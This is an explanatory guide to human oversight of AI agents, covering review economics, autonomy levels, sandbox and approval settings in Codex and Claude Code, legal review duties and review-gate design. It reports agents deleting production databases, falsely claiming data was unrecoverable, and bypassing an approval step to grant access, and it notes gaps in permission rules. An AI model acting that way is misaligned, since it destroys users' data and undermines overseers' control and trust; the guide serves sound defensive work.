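The catch rate is probably the number the shop knows least about. If the clerk catches only 20% of the errors, the threshold rises to £250, so a worse reviewer appears to justify less review. This happens because the formula compares only paying with a review and paying without one. When errors are expensive and reviewers seldom catch them, the shop may do better to take the payment tool away and have a clerk handle the claim from the start.

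*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies the same calculation in minutes. A full check of a draft takes 27 minutes and finds every error, while an error that escapes wastes ten hours. Checking therefore saves time when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. In an experiment with 540 sessions, an AI reviewer that knew the true error rate nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and switched between the two near 4.5%. A shop seldom knows its true error rate, and without it the break-even calculation is only as reliable as the shop's estimate of that rate.

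Several costs are missing from the formula. One is delay. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model reviewers' time as a queue, in which the average wait is proportional to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the share of the reviewers' capacity already in use. At 80% this factor is 4, and at 95% it is 19, so a modest increase in approval requests can make every customer wait much longer. The true cost of a review includes the delay it imposes on the other claims. If that brings *c* to £2, the threshold doubles to about £167. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that busy reviewers have a rational reason to check fewer outputs, although this is a result about their model and not an observation of real clerks.

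Reviewers also refuse some correct actions. Suppose the clerk wrongly refuses 1% of valid refunds, and each wrongful refusal costs the shop £20 in complaints and lost custom. That cost adds about 20p to the average cost of a review and raises the threshold from £83 to about £100.

Rare catastrophes are the most serious omission. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the order database, at a cost of £500,000, the expected loss is 50p. A reviewer with a 60% catch rate would save 30p of that, so a £1 review doesn't pay for itself. Averages are a fair guide for small refunds, because the shop makes thousands of them and the losses even out, but not for a loss that could close the shop. Actions that could cause such a loss need a fixed rule, as do those that the law reserves for people.

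The formula also treats errors as unrelated, while the purchasing agent made the same error forty times. Darapaneni and colleagues allow for this with a model of the average cost per action, where *a* is the share of actions that run without review:

$$T(a) = c(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a)$$

Here *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and *β* is the extent to which errors spread when nobody is checking. The model assumes that a review catches everything. If *h* is greater than *c*, the cheapest choice is to review every action. If it is smaller, the best share to leave unreviewed is

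$$a^* = \frac{c-h}{2\beta h}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With *β* at 1.5 and *h* at 30% of the cost of a review, the shop should leave 78% of actions unreviewed and check the rest. With *h* at 80%, it should leave only 8%. Nobody has measured these quantities in a live system, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, so the percentages are illustrations. The model still gives a reason to check a sample of small refunds even though no single one justifies the cost. Somebody might then have noticed the purchasing agent's mistake after five orders.

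### Promotion, demotion and expiry

An assistant's autonomy level should change when its error rate does. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent has a separate level for each skill and cannot promote itself. Promotion requires evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded decision by a person, while demotion is automatic when quality drops. It makes sense for demotion to be easier, because a late demotion means more wrong payments, while a late promotion wastes only some of a clerk's time.

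Kang allows a type of task to move to lighter oversight after at least 20 clean releases in a row, with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and the approval of the compliance department. The task moves to heavier oversight immediately after an anomaly, a security incident, a change in regulation or a widening of the task.

Twenty runs without a failure are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20, so at the usual 95% confidence the record can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 14%. An assistant that gets 2% of refunds wrong would pass the same test about two times out of three. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 2%, the shop would need 149 correct refunds in a row. It would also have to set the test period in advance, because even a poor assistant will eventually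 produce a clean streak if the shop waits long enough.

The rejection rate has a different weakness, because it is low both when the agent makes few mistakes and when the reviewers approve everything. Planting known errors among the approval requests helps tell these cases apart, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends it.

*READY or Not* (2026) sets a better standard for judging the record. It chooses its thresholds on one set of cases and then tests the system on 375 others. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence range reaches the target, so a good average isn't enough. The results still depended heavily on an assumption about how often human reviewers are right, so a shop that copies this method should measure the accuracy of its clerks as well as its assistant.

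A convincing record for the refund assistant would cover recent refunds of the same kind and size as those it will pay alone, handled by the same release bundle. Someone other than the approving clerk should have checked the outcomes. Five hundred correct refunds of £10 are weak evidence about refunds of £80, which may attract different claimants. The shop also needs to know how well its clerks did without the assistant. Code.mil advises teams to measure quality, review time and defect rate before they expand an AI's role, so that they have a baseline.

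After a promotion lets refunds up to £80 go out unreviewed, nobody records which of them were wrong. Complaints are then the only record of errors that could trigger automatic demotion, and customers don't complain about being overpaid, so the shop has to keep checking a random sample. Test results can also trigger a demotion. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, automatically withdraws a level when repeated tests or live results get worse, for instance after a model upgrade.

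Making permissions expire guards against changes that trigger no alarm. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should remain justified by current evidence and operating conditions, which an approval from last year can't guarantee. Rahangdale and colleagues have clinics recalculate their score every quarter and after any material change. The simplest version for the shop is an end date on each permission. If the shop raised the limit to £80 based on its spring claims, the permission could lapse in November, before the Christmas gift returns arrive. Refunds above £50 would then go back to the clerk unless a manager renewed the permission using newer figures.

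## Enforcing the levels with permissions and sandboxes

A permission's expiry date has to be enforced outside the model. If the shop writes "pay up to £80 until 1 November" only in the system prompt, the assistant can still pay £80 in December, because nothing prevents it from disregarding the instruction. A limit set in the payment system would block the payment.

Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Instructions influence what the model tries to do, while the program around the model determines what it can do. Instructions are still worth writing because a refund assistant that has the limit in its prompt can tell a customer that a clerk needs to look at her claim, instead of proposing a payment that fails.

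### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where people describe the software they want and an AI agent builds it. Fortune (2025) reported, largely from Lemkin's social media posts, that the agent deleted the app's live database during a "code and action freeze", when nobody should change the live system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and wrote that this "should never be possible".

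The freeze existed only as written instructions. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters, and says that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The agent was also working on the same database as the live app, although SaaStr had assumed that the development version had its own. An agent doing development work could therefore delete live business data, with no safeguard except those instructions.

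No attacker was involved either, and the person giving the instructions wanted the agent to follow them. Limits in a prompt can therefore fail even without hostile text like the message in OpenAI's example, where a customer tells the system to ignore its instructions.

The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. That is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can generate a plausible but false account of its behaviour. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, a claim much easier to check, and he then restored it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

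Masad announced separate databases for development and production, a better rollback system, and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. Separating the databases looks like the most important change because it puts the live data out of the agent's reach regardless of its instructions. Replit now documents this arrangement, in which the published app uses the production database and the editor uses the development one. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. To enforce one, the platform would have to revoke everyone's right to change the live system, including the agent's, until a named person restored it.

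Lemkin was lucky that a usable copy survived. Adobe's *3 Risk Checks for Developers Before Vibe Code Becomes a Production Problem* (2026) cites a later case in which the company PocketOS said its coding agent wiped its production database and the backups within seconds, causing an outage. Backups make a deletion reversible only if the agent's credentials can't delete them too.

### One refund, from proposal to payment

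The shop can put controls at several points between a customer's claim and the payment. Suppose a £70 casserole dish arrives chipped, and the assistant is allowed to pay up to £50 without approval.

The first control is the tool list, which the developer writes before any customer contacts the assistant. The assistant can only look up orders, issue refunds and send messages. Limiting it to the tools its task requires follows the principle of least privilege, which also applies to the inputs each tool accepts. If the refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and always refunds the card used for the purchase, a customer can't persuade the assistant to send the money to a different account. If the tool accepted any account number, preventing this would depend on the model's judgement.

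The model reads the claim and proposes a £70 refund on order 5120. The program around the model then checks its permission rules. One rule blocks any refund larger than the order, another allows refunds up to £50, and a third holds everything else for approval. The program holds the refund and sends a clerk an approval request.

The request should show the order, the amount and the customer's photo from the shop's own records, because a summary by the assistant could repeat a false claim from the customer's message. The clerk looks at the photo and allows the refund. Her approval should cover only this tool call, so if the assistant then proposes a £90 refund, the program has to request approval again.

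The assistant has its own key to the payment system, separate from the clerks' keys, which can only issue refunds. The payment system limits this key to £50 per refund and £1,000 a day, so it will still reject a £500 refund if a developer accidentally deletes the permission rule while updating the program.

It would also refuse the £70 refund that the clerk has just approved. The shop could raise the limit on the assistant's key, but then a single faulty rule would expose the larger amount. It seems better to send the payment with the clerk's own key, which has a higher limit, when she approves the refund. This takes more work to build, but the assistant never has the authority to make large payments.

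The payment system is also the right place for checks that depend on other payments. If the customer writes twice and two copies of the assistant handle her messages at the same time, each may find that the order hasn't been refunded yet. Both refunds go through the payment system, so it can refuse the second.

Besides the tool call and its result, the log should record the rule that held the refund and the clerk who allowed it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that its coding agent, Codex, can export this kind of log, including whether a tool call was approved or denied and whether the decision came from a user or from the configuration. After a wrong refund, the shop could use this to decide whether to correct a rule or talk to a clerk. Codex doesn't export these logs by default, so an organisation has to turn the feature on before it needs them.

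OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex internally, says that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a changed file or an attempted connection. Its staff use the agent's logs to find out what the user asked for and why the agent acted. In the shop, the payment system's log would show a £70 refund to a card, but only the assistant's log would connect the refund to a photo of a chipped dish.

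### What Codex can touch and when it must ask

A coding agent needs similar controls over files and commands. Codex splits them into two settings that users can change independently. The sandbox mode determines what the agent's commands can reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for approval. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which also restricts any other program that Codex starts.

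OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common modes. In "read-only", Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In "workspace-write", it can also edit files in the workspace, usually the project's folder, and run routine commands there. Network access is off by default. "Danger-full-access" removes the restrictions on files and the network.

Codex also has three common approval policies. Under "untrusted", it asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. Under "never", it doesn't ask. The table shows how the two settings combine.

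| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What Codex can do |
|---|---|---|
| read-only | untrusted | Run commands known only to read; it asks about the rest |
| read-only | on-request | Read files and answer questions; it asks before editing, running commands or using the network |
| read-only | never | Read files, and nothing else |
| workspace-write | untrusted | Read and edit files in the workspace; it asks before running untrusted commands |
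| workspace-write | on-request | Edit files and run commands in the workspace; it asks before editing elsewhere or using the network |
| workspace-write | never | The same work in the workspace, with no way to ask for more |
| danger-full-access | never | Act without a sandbox or approval requests |

Combining "danger-full-access" with "on-request" makes little sense, because that policy has Codex ask at a boundary which no longer exists.

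The "never" approval policy appears in both the most and the least restrictive rows, so it isn't necessarily the riskiest. With "read-only", it suits an overnight job that examines code and writes a report. The approval policy mainly affects how often Codex interrupts someone, while the sandbox limits the damage it can do when nobody is there to answer. An agent that works unattended therefore needs the tighter sandbox, though a user who is tired of interruptions may be tempted to remove both the approvals and the sandbox.

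In the refund assistant, the limits on the payment key correspond to the sandbox, and the rule that holds larger refunds for a clerk corresponds to the approval policy. If the key were limited to £50 and no clerk were on duty overnight, the assistant could still pay small claims, and larger ones would wait until morning.

Codex recommends "workspace-write" with "on-request" for folders under version control, where a developer can undo an unwanted edit, and "read-only" for other folders. Even in a writable workspace, it protects some folders from changes, including those that contain the project's version history and Codex's own configuration. Without this protection, an agent could damage the history that a developer needs to undo its work, or loosen its own settings.

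OpenAI has changed the names of these settings and may change them again. Its newer interface offers "Ask for approval", "Auto-review" and "Full access". The first combines "workspace-write" with "on-request" and makes the user the reviewer, while the second sends eligible requests to an automated reviewer. Inventive HQ, a third-party guide, reports that OpenAI has retired the "untrusted" policy and that a configuration that still uses it can stop Codex from starting. OpenAI's *Sandbox* still lists the policy, so an administrator should check whether the installed version supports it.

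OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles, a possible replacement for the sandbox modes that is in beta. Each profile combines rules about files with rules about websites. For example, a profile could let Codex edit a project and reach two websites, but not open the files that hold the project's passwords. Profiles don't combine with the older settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains an old sandbox mode, even one the team has forgotten, Codex uses the old settings and ignores the profile, unless an administrator has issued a list of permitted profiles.

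### Claude Code's rules and who can change them

Claude Code can allow an action, ask about it or deny it, which are the three settings that GitLab recommends. A rule can cover a whole tool or only some uses of it. If a rule denies a whole tool, Claude Code removes it from the list of tools the model receives. The tool stays on the list if the rule denies only some uses, and Claude Code blocks those uses when the model attempts them.

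Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud service therefore also blocks a harmless command that lists files, even if a narrower rule allows it. In Codex's permission profiles, the more specific file rule generally takes precedence, so a user can deny access to a documents folder but allow access to one folder inside it. Someone who uses both products could easily misread a rule in one by assuming it works as it does in the other.

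Rules about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, can also fail because they match the command's wording. A rule that blocks "git push", which sends code to another server, can miss the same command written with an extra option. A rule that denies access to a file applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to common commands, but not to a Python script that opens the file. Anthropic says that a shell rule isn't a security boundary and recommends the sandbox for restrictions that must hold.

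Claude Code's sandbox has the opposite gap. It covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not every other tool. If the shop connected its refund tool to Claude Code as an outside service, the sandbox wouldn't stop a wrong refund, and the shop would have to rely on the permission rules and the payment system. Codex always requires approval for an action through a connected app if the tool declares the action destructive, so this protection depends on the tool's developer labelling the action correctly.

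Who can change the permission rules matters as much as what the rules allow. Claude Code reads settings from the user's own file, a project file that the team shares, a personal file for that project and the command line. Managed settings, which an organisation's administrator issues, take precedence over all of these, and users generally can't override them. A denial at any level overrides permission at every other level, so a developer can add to the employer's restrictions but can't remove them. An administrator can also make the managed settings the only source of permission rules.

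Despite the order of precedence, a settings file downloaded with someone else's code might give the agent permissions that the developer never chose. Claude Code therefore applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately, but applies its allow rules only after the user agrees to trust the folder. Anthropic also prevents a project file from turning on "bypassPermissions", a mode in which Claude Code skips its approval requests.

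Managed settings help protect deny rules from mods, which are extensions that users can install to answer permission checks. A mod can approve an action that a deny rule forbids if the computer has neither managed settings nor a login from a Team or Enterprise plan. With either one, the denial stands by default. A company that relies on a deny rule in each developer's personal file may therefore have less protection than it thinks.

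OpenAI uses administrator controls for its own staff. The configuration it published in May 2026 permits only the "read-only" and "workspace-write" modes, so employees can't select full access. Its network policy allows the sites that Codex is expected to need, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Read-only commands for inspecting code changes and servers run outside the sandbox without approval, so developers don't have to approve routine work.

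### How users loosen the levels

Many users change their permission settings when they can. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts an interpreter such as Python.

An interpreter is a program that runs whatever code it receives. A Python script can delete files, contact a website or start other programs, so a rule that allows all Python commands permits nearly as much as a rule that allows everything. Anthropic treats the two rules as essentially equivalent. The 5% and 43% seem more likely to be shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. If they are shares of only the users who had written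 rules, about half of those users had written a very broad one.

Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permission checks. The figure counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. It also doesn't distinguish sessions on a developer's own computer from those in a sealed container, where Anthropic intends the mode to be used. Bypassing the checks may be sensible in a container with no valuable data and no network connection.

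A third figure, 62%, is harder to interpret because it covers users who had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Clicking "don't ask again" can be quite harmless, as when a developer would otherwise approve the same test command forty times a day. But Claude Code saves that choice as a rule for all later sessions in the same project, so a permission granted to finish one afternoon's work can remain in force for months.

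All these numbers come from Anthropic's own usage data, published in an article explaining why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated reviewer. Anthropic had a reason to stress how badly the old arrangement worked, and nobody outside the company has checked the figures.

OpenAI has described the same behaviour, though in less detail. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a "sizable minority" of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". They also report that users switch to full access to avoid the restrictions. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approval requests, so a rule that looked like permission for one command removed every limit. These users worked at an AI company, so a lack of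 technical knowledge probably isn't the main explanation.

Trębacz and colleagues blame interruptions for developers turning off approval requests. In their illustration of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 need to cross its boundary. With manual approval, a person would have to answer a request about once every fourteen actions, often just to let the agent fetch a web page. Developers who want the agent to work unattended therefore have an obvious reason to turn the requests off.

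Each broad rule raises the agent's autonomy level without the evidence that a promotion should require. The company's inventory may still list the agent as needing approval for consequential actions when, on a particular laptop, it no longer needs approval for anything. Administrators can find these mismatches by comparing the inventory with the settings in force on each machine. They can also forbid the broadest choices, since both products let them disable the unrestricted mode. Claude Code's automated-review mode also ignores allow rules that would let any code run.

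Forbidding the broad rules doesn't reduce the interruptions that led people to write them. If developers constantly approve downloads from the same three websites, the administrator can add those sites to the permitted list and leave the rest of the network closed. *Sandbox* similarly suggests adding the folders a task needs and writing narrow rules for particular commands, rather than opening everything. In the shop, clerks who are tired of approving £55 refunds have a fair complaint. The shop should respond by checking its error rate and perhaps raising the limit to £60, rather than giving them a button that says "always allow refunds".

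### What remains inside the boundary

A sandbox doesn't make the actions inside it safe. If a developer leaves the password for the live database in a project folder, an agent in "workspace-write" can read it. The network settings determine whether the agent can then use it. In its cloud version, OpenAI first runs the setup program that needs stored passwords and keys, then removes them before the agent starts work. This is a better safeguard than telling the agent not to look at them.

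The boundary can also be weaker than the settings suggest. In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems, in some cases because someone had misconfigured the environment. Codex's sandbox can also fail inside a container, which may block operating system features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises users to make the container itself the boundary and run Codex with full access inside it. This can be sound, but it exposes anything in the container to a malicious project, including Codex's credentials.

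Administrators should therefore test the boundary as well as read the configuration. Codex includes a command that runs any program inside its sandbox, so an administrator can try to write a file outside the workspace and check that the attempt fails. To run a similar test without the model, a developer at the shop can use the assistant's key to request a £51 refund on a test order directly from the payment system. If the refund goes through, the payment system isn't enforcing the £50 limit, which exists only in the prompt or in the program around the model.

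## Mandatory human review: legal duties and the design of a review step

The shop can choose which refunds a permission rule holds until a clerk answers, but the law requires a person to be involved in some other decisions. These laws give little detail about the review itself, so an organisation has to design a review gate, a point that an output, action or change cannot pass until a named reviewer has accepted it.

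### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, as well as AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the requirements in July 2026. The requirements for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The requirements for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

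A refund assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a system that ranked applicants for the clerk's job would be. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that "It is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis. The classification depends on the system's purpose and how the organisation uses it.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency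 to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). The July amendment didn't change the wording of the duty to assign oversight, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the amended Act.

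Neither article requires a person to approve every output, except when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data. In that case, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If this check would be disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

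For other high-risk systems, oversight has to be proportionate to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. The Act doesn't specify how many outputs someone must check, how long a check should take or what share of errors a reviewer should catch. A monitoring screen and a stop button might be enough for one system, while another might need a signature on every decision. The duty concerning automation bias is also modest, since a warning banner can make a reviewer aware of the bias without helping her find the error.

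The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a different test, which already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

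The difficult words are "solely" and "similarly significant". Automatically refusing someone a £38 refund probably doesn't affect them that seriously, but refusing them a mortgage does. Adding a person at the end doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that legislators were still negotiating them when the AI Act's amendment passed.

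### Dismissals in California

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone, and an employer that "primarily relies" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use that output for the decision. The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, so an attendance tracker could count as well as a language model.

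National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. The reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that she is on protected leave, so the employer can't use the output to discipline her. But the law allows a reviewer to corroborate the decision with either the data behind the output or other relevant information. A reviewer who rereads only the timecards will find the same absences and may confirm the mistake.

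An earlier version of the bill would have guarded against this better. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, it required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reported that a manager must back up the decision with other evidence, which is stricter than the enacted wording. Legislators also narrowed the bill by removing "deactivation", the usual term for closing a gig worker's account, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

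The law doesn't define "primarily relies". A manager might read a low productivity score and then recall poor work that she had never thought serious. It would be hard to establish how much the score had influenced her. The law partly addresses this problem through the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it met the review and notice requirements. Employers therefore have good reason to record each review, although the civil penalty is only $500 per violation.

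A shop's own review step could bring it under this law. If a California shop scored its clerks on approvals per hour and used the scores to discipline the slowest, a manager would have to corroborate each case. The manager might find that a clerk was slow because, unlike the others, they opened the photos.

### Recommendations a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses human review as a criterion for deciding which software it regulates. A 2016 law excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

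Among other criteria, the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. The professional also should not be meant to rely primarily on a recommendation when diagnosing or treating a patient, according to the test as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy. An article in the National Law Review says the developer should provide details including the inputs, methods, data sources, validation and limitations, with information specific to the patient. The FDA can regulate software that fails the test as a device, but failing doesn't make the software illegal.

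The FDA now also tolerates software that gives a single recommendation, if that is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Previously the software had to offer a list. With only one option shown, the clinician has to think of the alternatives herself, which makes the supporting evidence more important.

Clinicians also need time to use that evidence. Another National Law Review article explains that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible. However, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency hasn't explained which decisions count as "time-critical". Covington also lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address.

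That omission matters for language models because the "basis" of their recommendations isn't clear. The model's own explanation is weak evidence of it, as it was when the Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked". It seems safer to show the clinician the test results and the relevant guideline, so that she can check the recommendation without relying on the model's explanation.

### Building the gate

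The first decision is which actions need human review. The shop might require it for every refund above £50 and every message that promises money. AWS recommends putting an automated filter before the human reviewers so they can spend their time on ambiguous cases instead of obvious violations. Someone needs to check the filter's rejections occasionally, because otherwise nobody will notice if it blocks valid claims.

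The assistant must also have no way to bypass the review step. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. Vuppala's remedy is for the application to refuse any such call from the assistant, whatever the reason.

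The reviewer needs enough knowledge to recognise a mistake and enough authority to stop it. A clerk who can allow a refund on her own but must ask her manager before refusing one lacks that authority. The reviewer should also be independent of the item under review. Kang applies this to software by preventing an agent that generates code from approving that code's deployment. In the shop, a clerk shouldn't approve a refund to herself or a friend.

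The shop must also know that a person gave the approval. An agent that can operate a web browser might be able to click the "approve" button on its own request. For riskier actions, Vuppala suggests requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical security key or a biometric check.

AWS recommends that each approval request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the steps so far. Reviewers should treat the reasoning with the most caution because it comes from the system under review. If the assistant writes "the photo clearly shows a crack", the clerk may mistake a reflection for a crack. The screen should show the photo, the order and the relevant part of the returns policy first. The shop could also hide the assistant's reasoning until the clerk has formed a view, though this would slow her down.

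The reviewer needs four choices: accept, edit, reject or escalate. Without the option to escalate, a clerk who suspects fraud but can't confirm it has to guess. If she can accept a claim with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, she has a reason to accept doubtful claims at the end of a long shift. Letting her choose from a short list of reasons for rejection would reduce the difference in effort. When she edits a reply, the program should send her exact text, because if the model polishes it, the result is a new draft that nobody has reviewed.

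In case no reviewer responds, AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The right default depends on the harm that waiting would do. If a refund is awaiting review, the system can withhold the money and tell the customer that the claim will take longer. But withholding an AI warning about a dangerous drug combination until someone reviews it could injure the patient, so it would probably be safer to display it at once, labelled as unreviewed.

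The record should contain the reviewer's identity, the decision, the reason and the time. Kang's heaviest tier also requires a copy of the reviewer's changes. Vuppala adds that the record should state what the reviewer saw. For example, if the shop rewrites its returns policy next month, the log needs to show the version the clerk read. Kang also suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something, as possible signs of fatigue, although a low rate of changes, like a low rejection rate, may only mean that the assistant is working well.

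### Why an approval should cover one item and expire

Vuppala illustrates a narrow approval with Emily, an invented employee who wants to view one dashboard. She confirms a record that names the agent, her account, the dashboard and the only action permitted, submitting a request for viewing access. The confirmation expires if the agent doesn't use it. Any change to the request needs a new confirmation, as with the clerk's approval of the £70 refund.

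Her confirmation only lets the agent ask for access. An authorised approver then decides whether to grant it, and a separate program makes the change using the details in the approval record, not the agent's description. Otherwise the agent could carry out something the approver hadn't agreed to. The same separation would suit the shop. When a clerk approves £70 for order 5120, the payment program should read the amount and order number from the clerk's approval.

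Approvals expire because the facts may change before the program acts on them. Suppose the clerk approves the refund on Monday, but the payment system is down until Thursday. By then the customer's bank may have returned her money, and a refund would pay her twice. The program should therefore check again just before payment that nobody has refunded the order and that the clerk still has authority to approve the refund. In Emily's case, the workflow stops for review if she has moved to another client since she asked.

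An approval should also work only once. If the connection fails after the payment but before the confirmation arrives, the program may send the request again. The payment system should recognise the repeated request and return the original result without making another payment. Vuppala recommends simulating this failure before launch.

The time limit on an approval should reflect how quickly the relevant facts usually change. A very short limit means clerks have to review the same claim again, while a long one leaves more time for the facts to change. A day might suit a refund, but an approval to buy at a quoted price may need to expire within minutes.

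People can also confuse approval of an item with approval of a use. Mahgoub, Singh and Mahgoub (2026), in *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Anatomy Education*, propose that universities approve particular uses of AI and revise those approvals as problems emerge. Nobody has yet tested their framework in practice. Under this framework, a department could approve the use of AI to draft exam questions and still have a lecturer check each one. Similarly, a manager who allows the refund assistant to draft replies hasn't approved any particular reply.

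### Every item, a sample, or afterwards

Reviewing every item before release is the only arrangement that gives each customer a chance of protection from an error, but it is also the most expensive. A shop that can't afford it may review a random sample, which tends to catch repeated errors but miss isolated ones.

Let *s* be the share of items in the sample, *d* the reviewers' catch rate and *k* the number of times the assistant makes the same mistake. If each chance of catching it is independent, the probability that someone catches it at least once is

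$$1-(1-sd)^k$$

If reviewers check a 5% sample and catch 60% of the mistakes in it, a mistake that happens once has a 3% chance of being caught. For a mistake that happens forty times, like the purchasing agent's orders, the chance of catching it at least once is about 70%. That figure assumes each catch is independent, which is optimistic, because reviewers who don't recognise a particular kind of error may miss it every time.

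Reviewers can also estimate the error rate from a random sample. If they examine 200 replies and find four wrong, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%. A sample of suspicious replies would probably contain more errors, but it couldn't be used to estimate how common they are overall. The shop could use both methods as long as it keeps the results separate.

The shop can review the sampled replies before or after sending them. Reviewing them first protects the customers who receive them but delays their answers. Reviewing them afterwards causes no delay, and is reasonable if a clerk can correct a mistake before it does much harm. Waiting for complaints can't replace this review, because a customer who believes a wrongful refusal won't complain.

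The law sometimes determines how many decisions a person must review, and when. California's rule applies to each dismissal or disciplinary decision in which the employer primarily relies on the software, so checking one case in twenty would not be enough. The biometric rule requires two people to check each match before anyone acts on it. Under the GDPR's contract and consent exceptions, human intervention can come after the decision, when the person asks for it. Article 14 of the AI Act leaves more discretion. Reviewing a sample might be defensible for routine outputs of a high-risk system, but it would be hard to defend for rejected job applications, where each error could keep someone from getting a job.

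### A clinical note, a code change and a refund reply

The same gate needs different reviewers and evidence in different settings. The table shows a possible design for each.

| | Clinical note | Code change | Draft refund reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The clinician who saw the patient | A developer who didn't ask the agent for the change | A clerk who knows the returns policy |
| Evidence | A transcript of the visit and the patient's record | The changed lines, test results and a security scan | The customer's message, her photo, the order and the policy |
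| What cancels the approval | An edit after signature | Any further change to the code | A new message from the customer |
| If nobody answers | The note remains an unsigned draft | The code stays out of the live system | The customer receives a notice of the delay |

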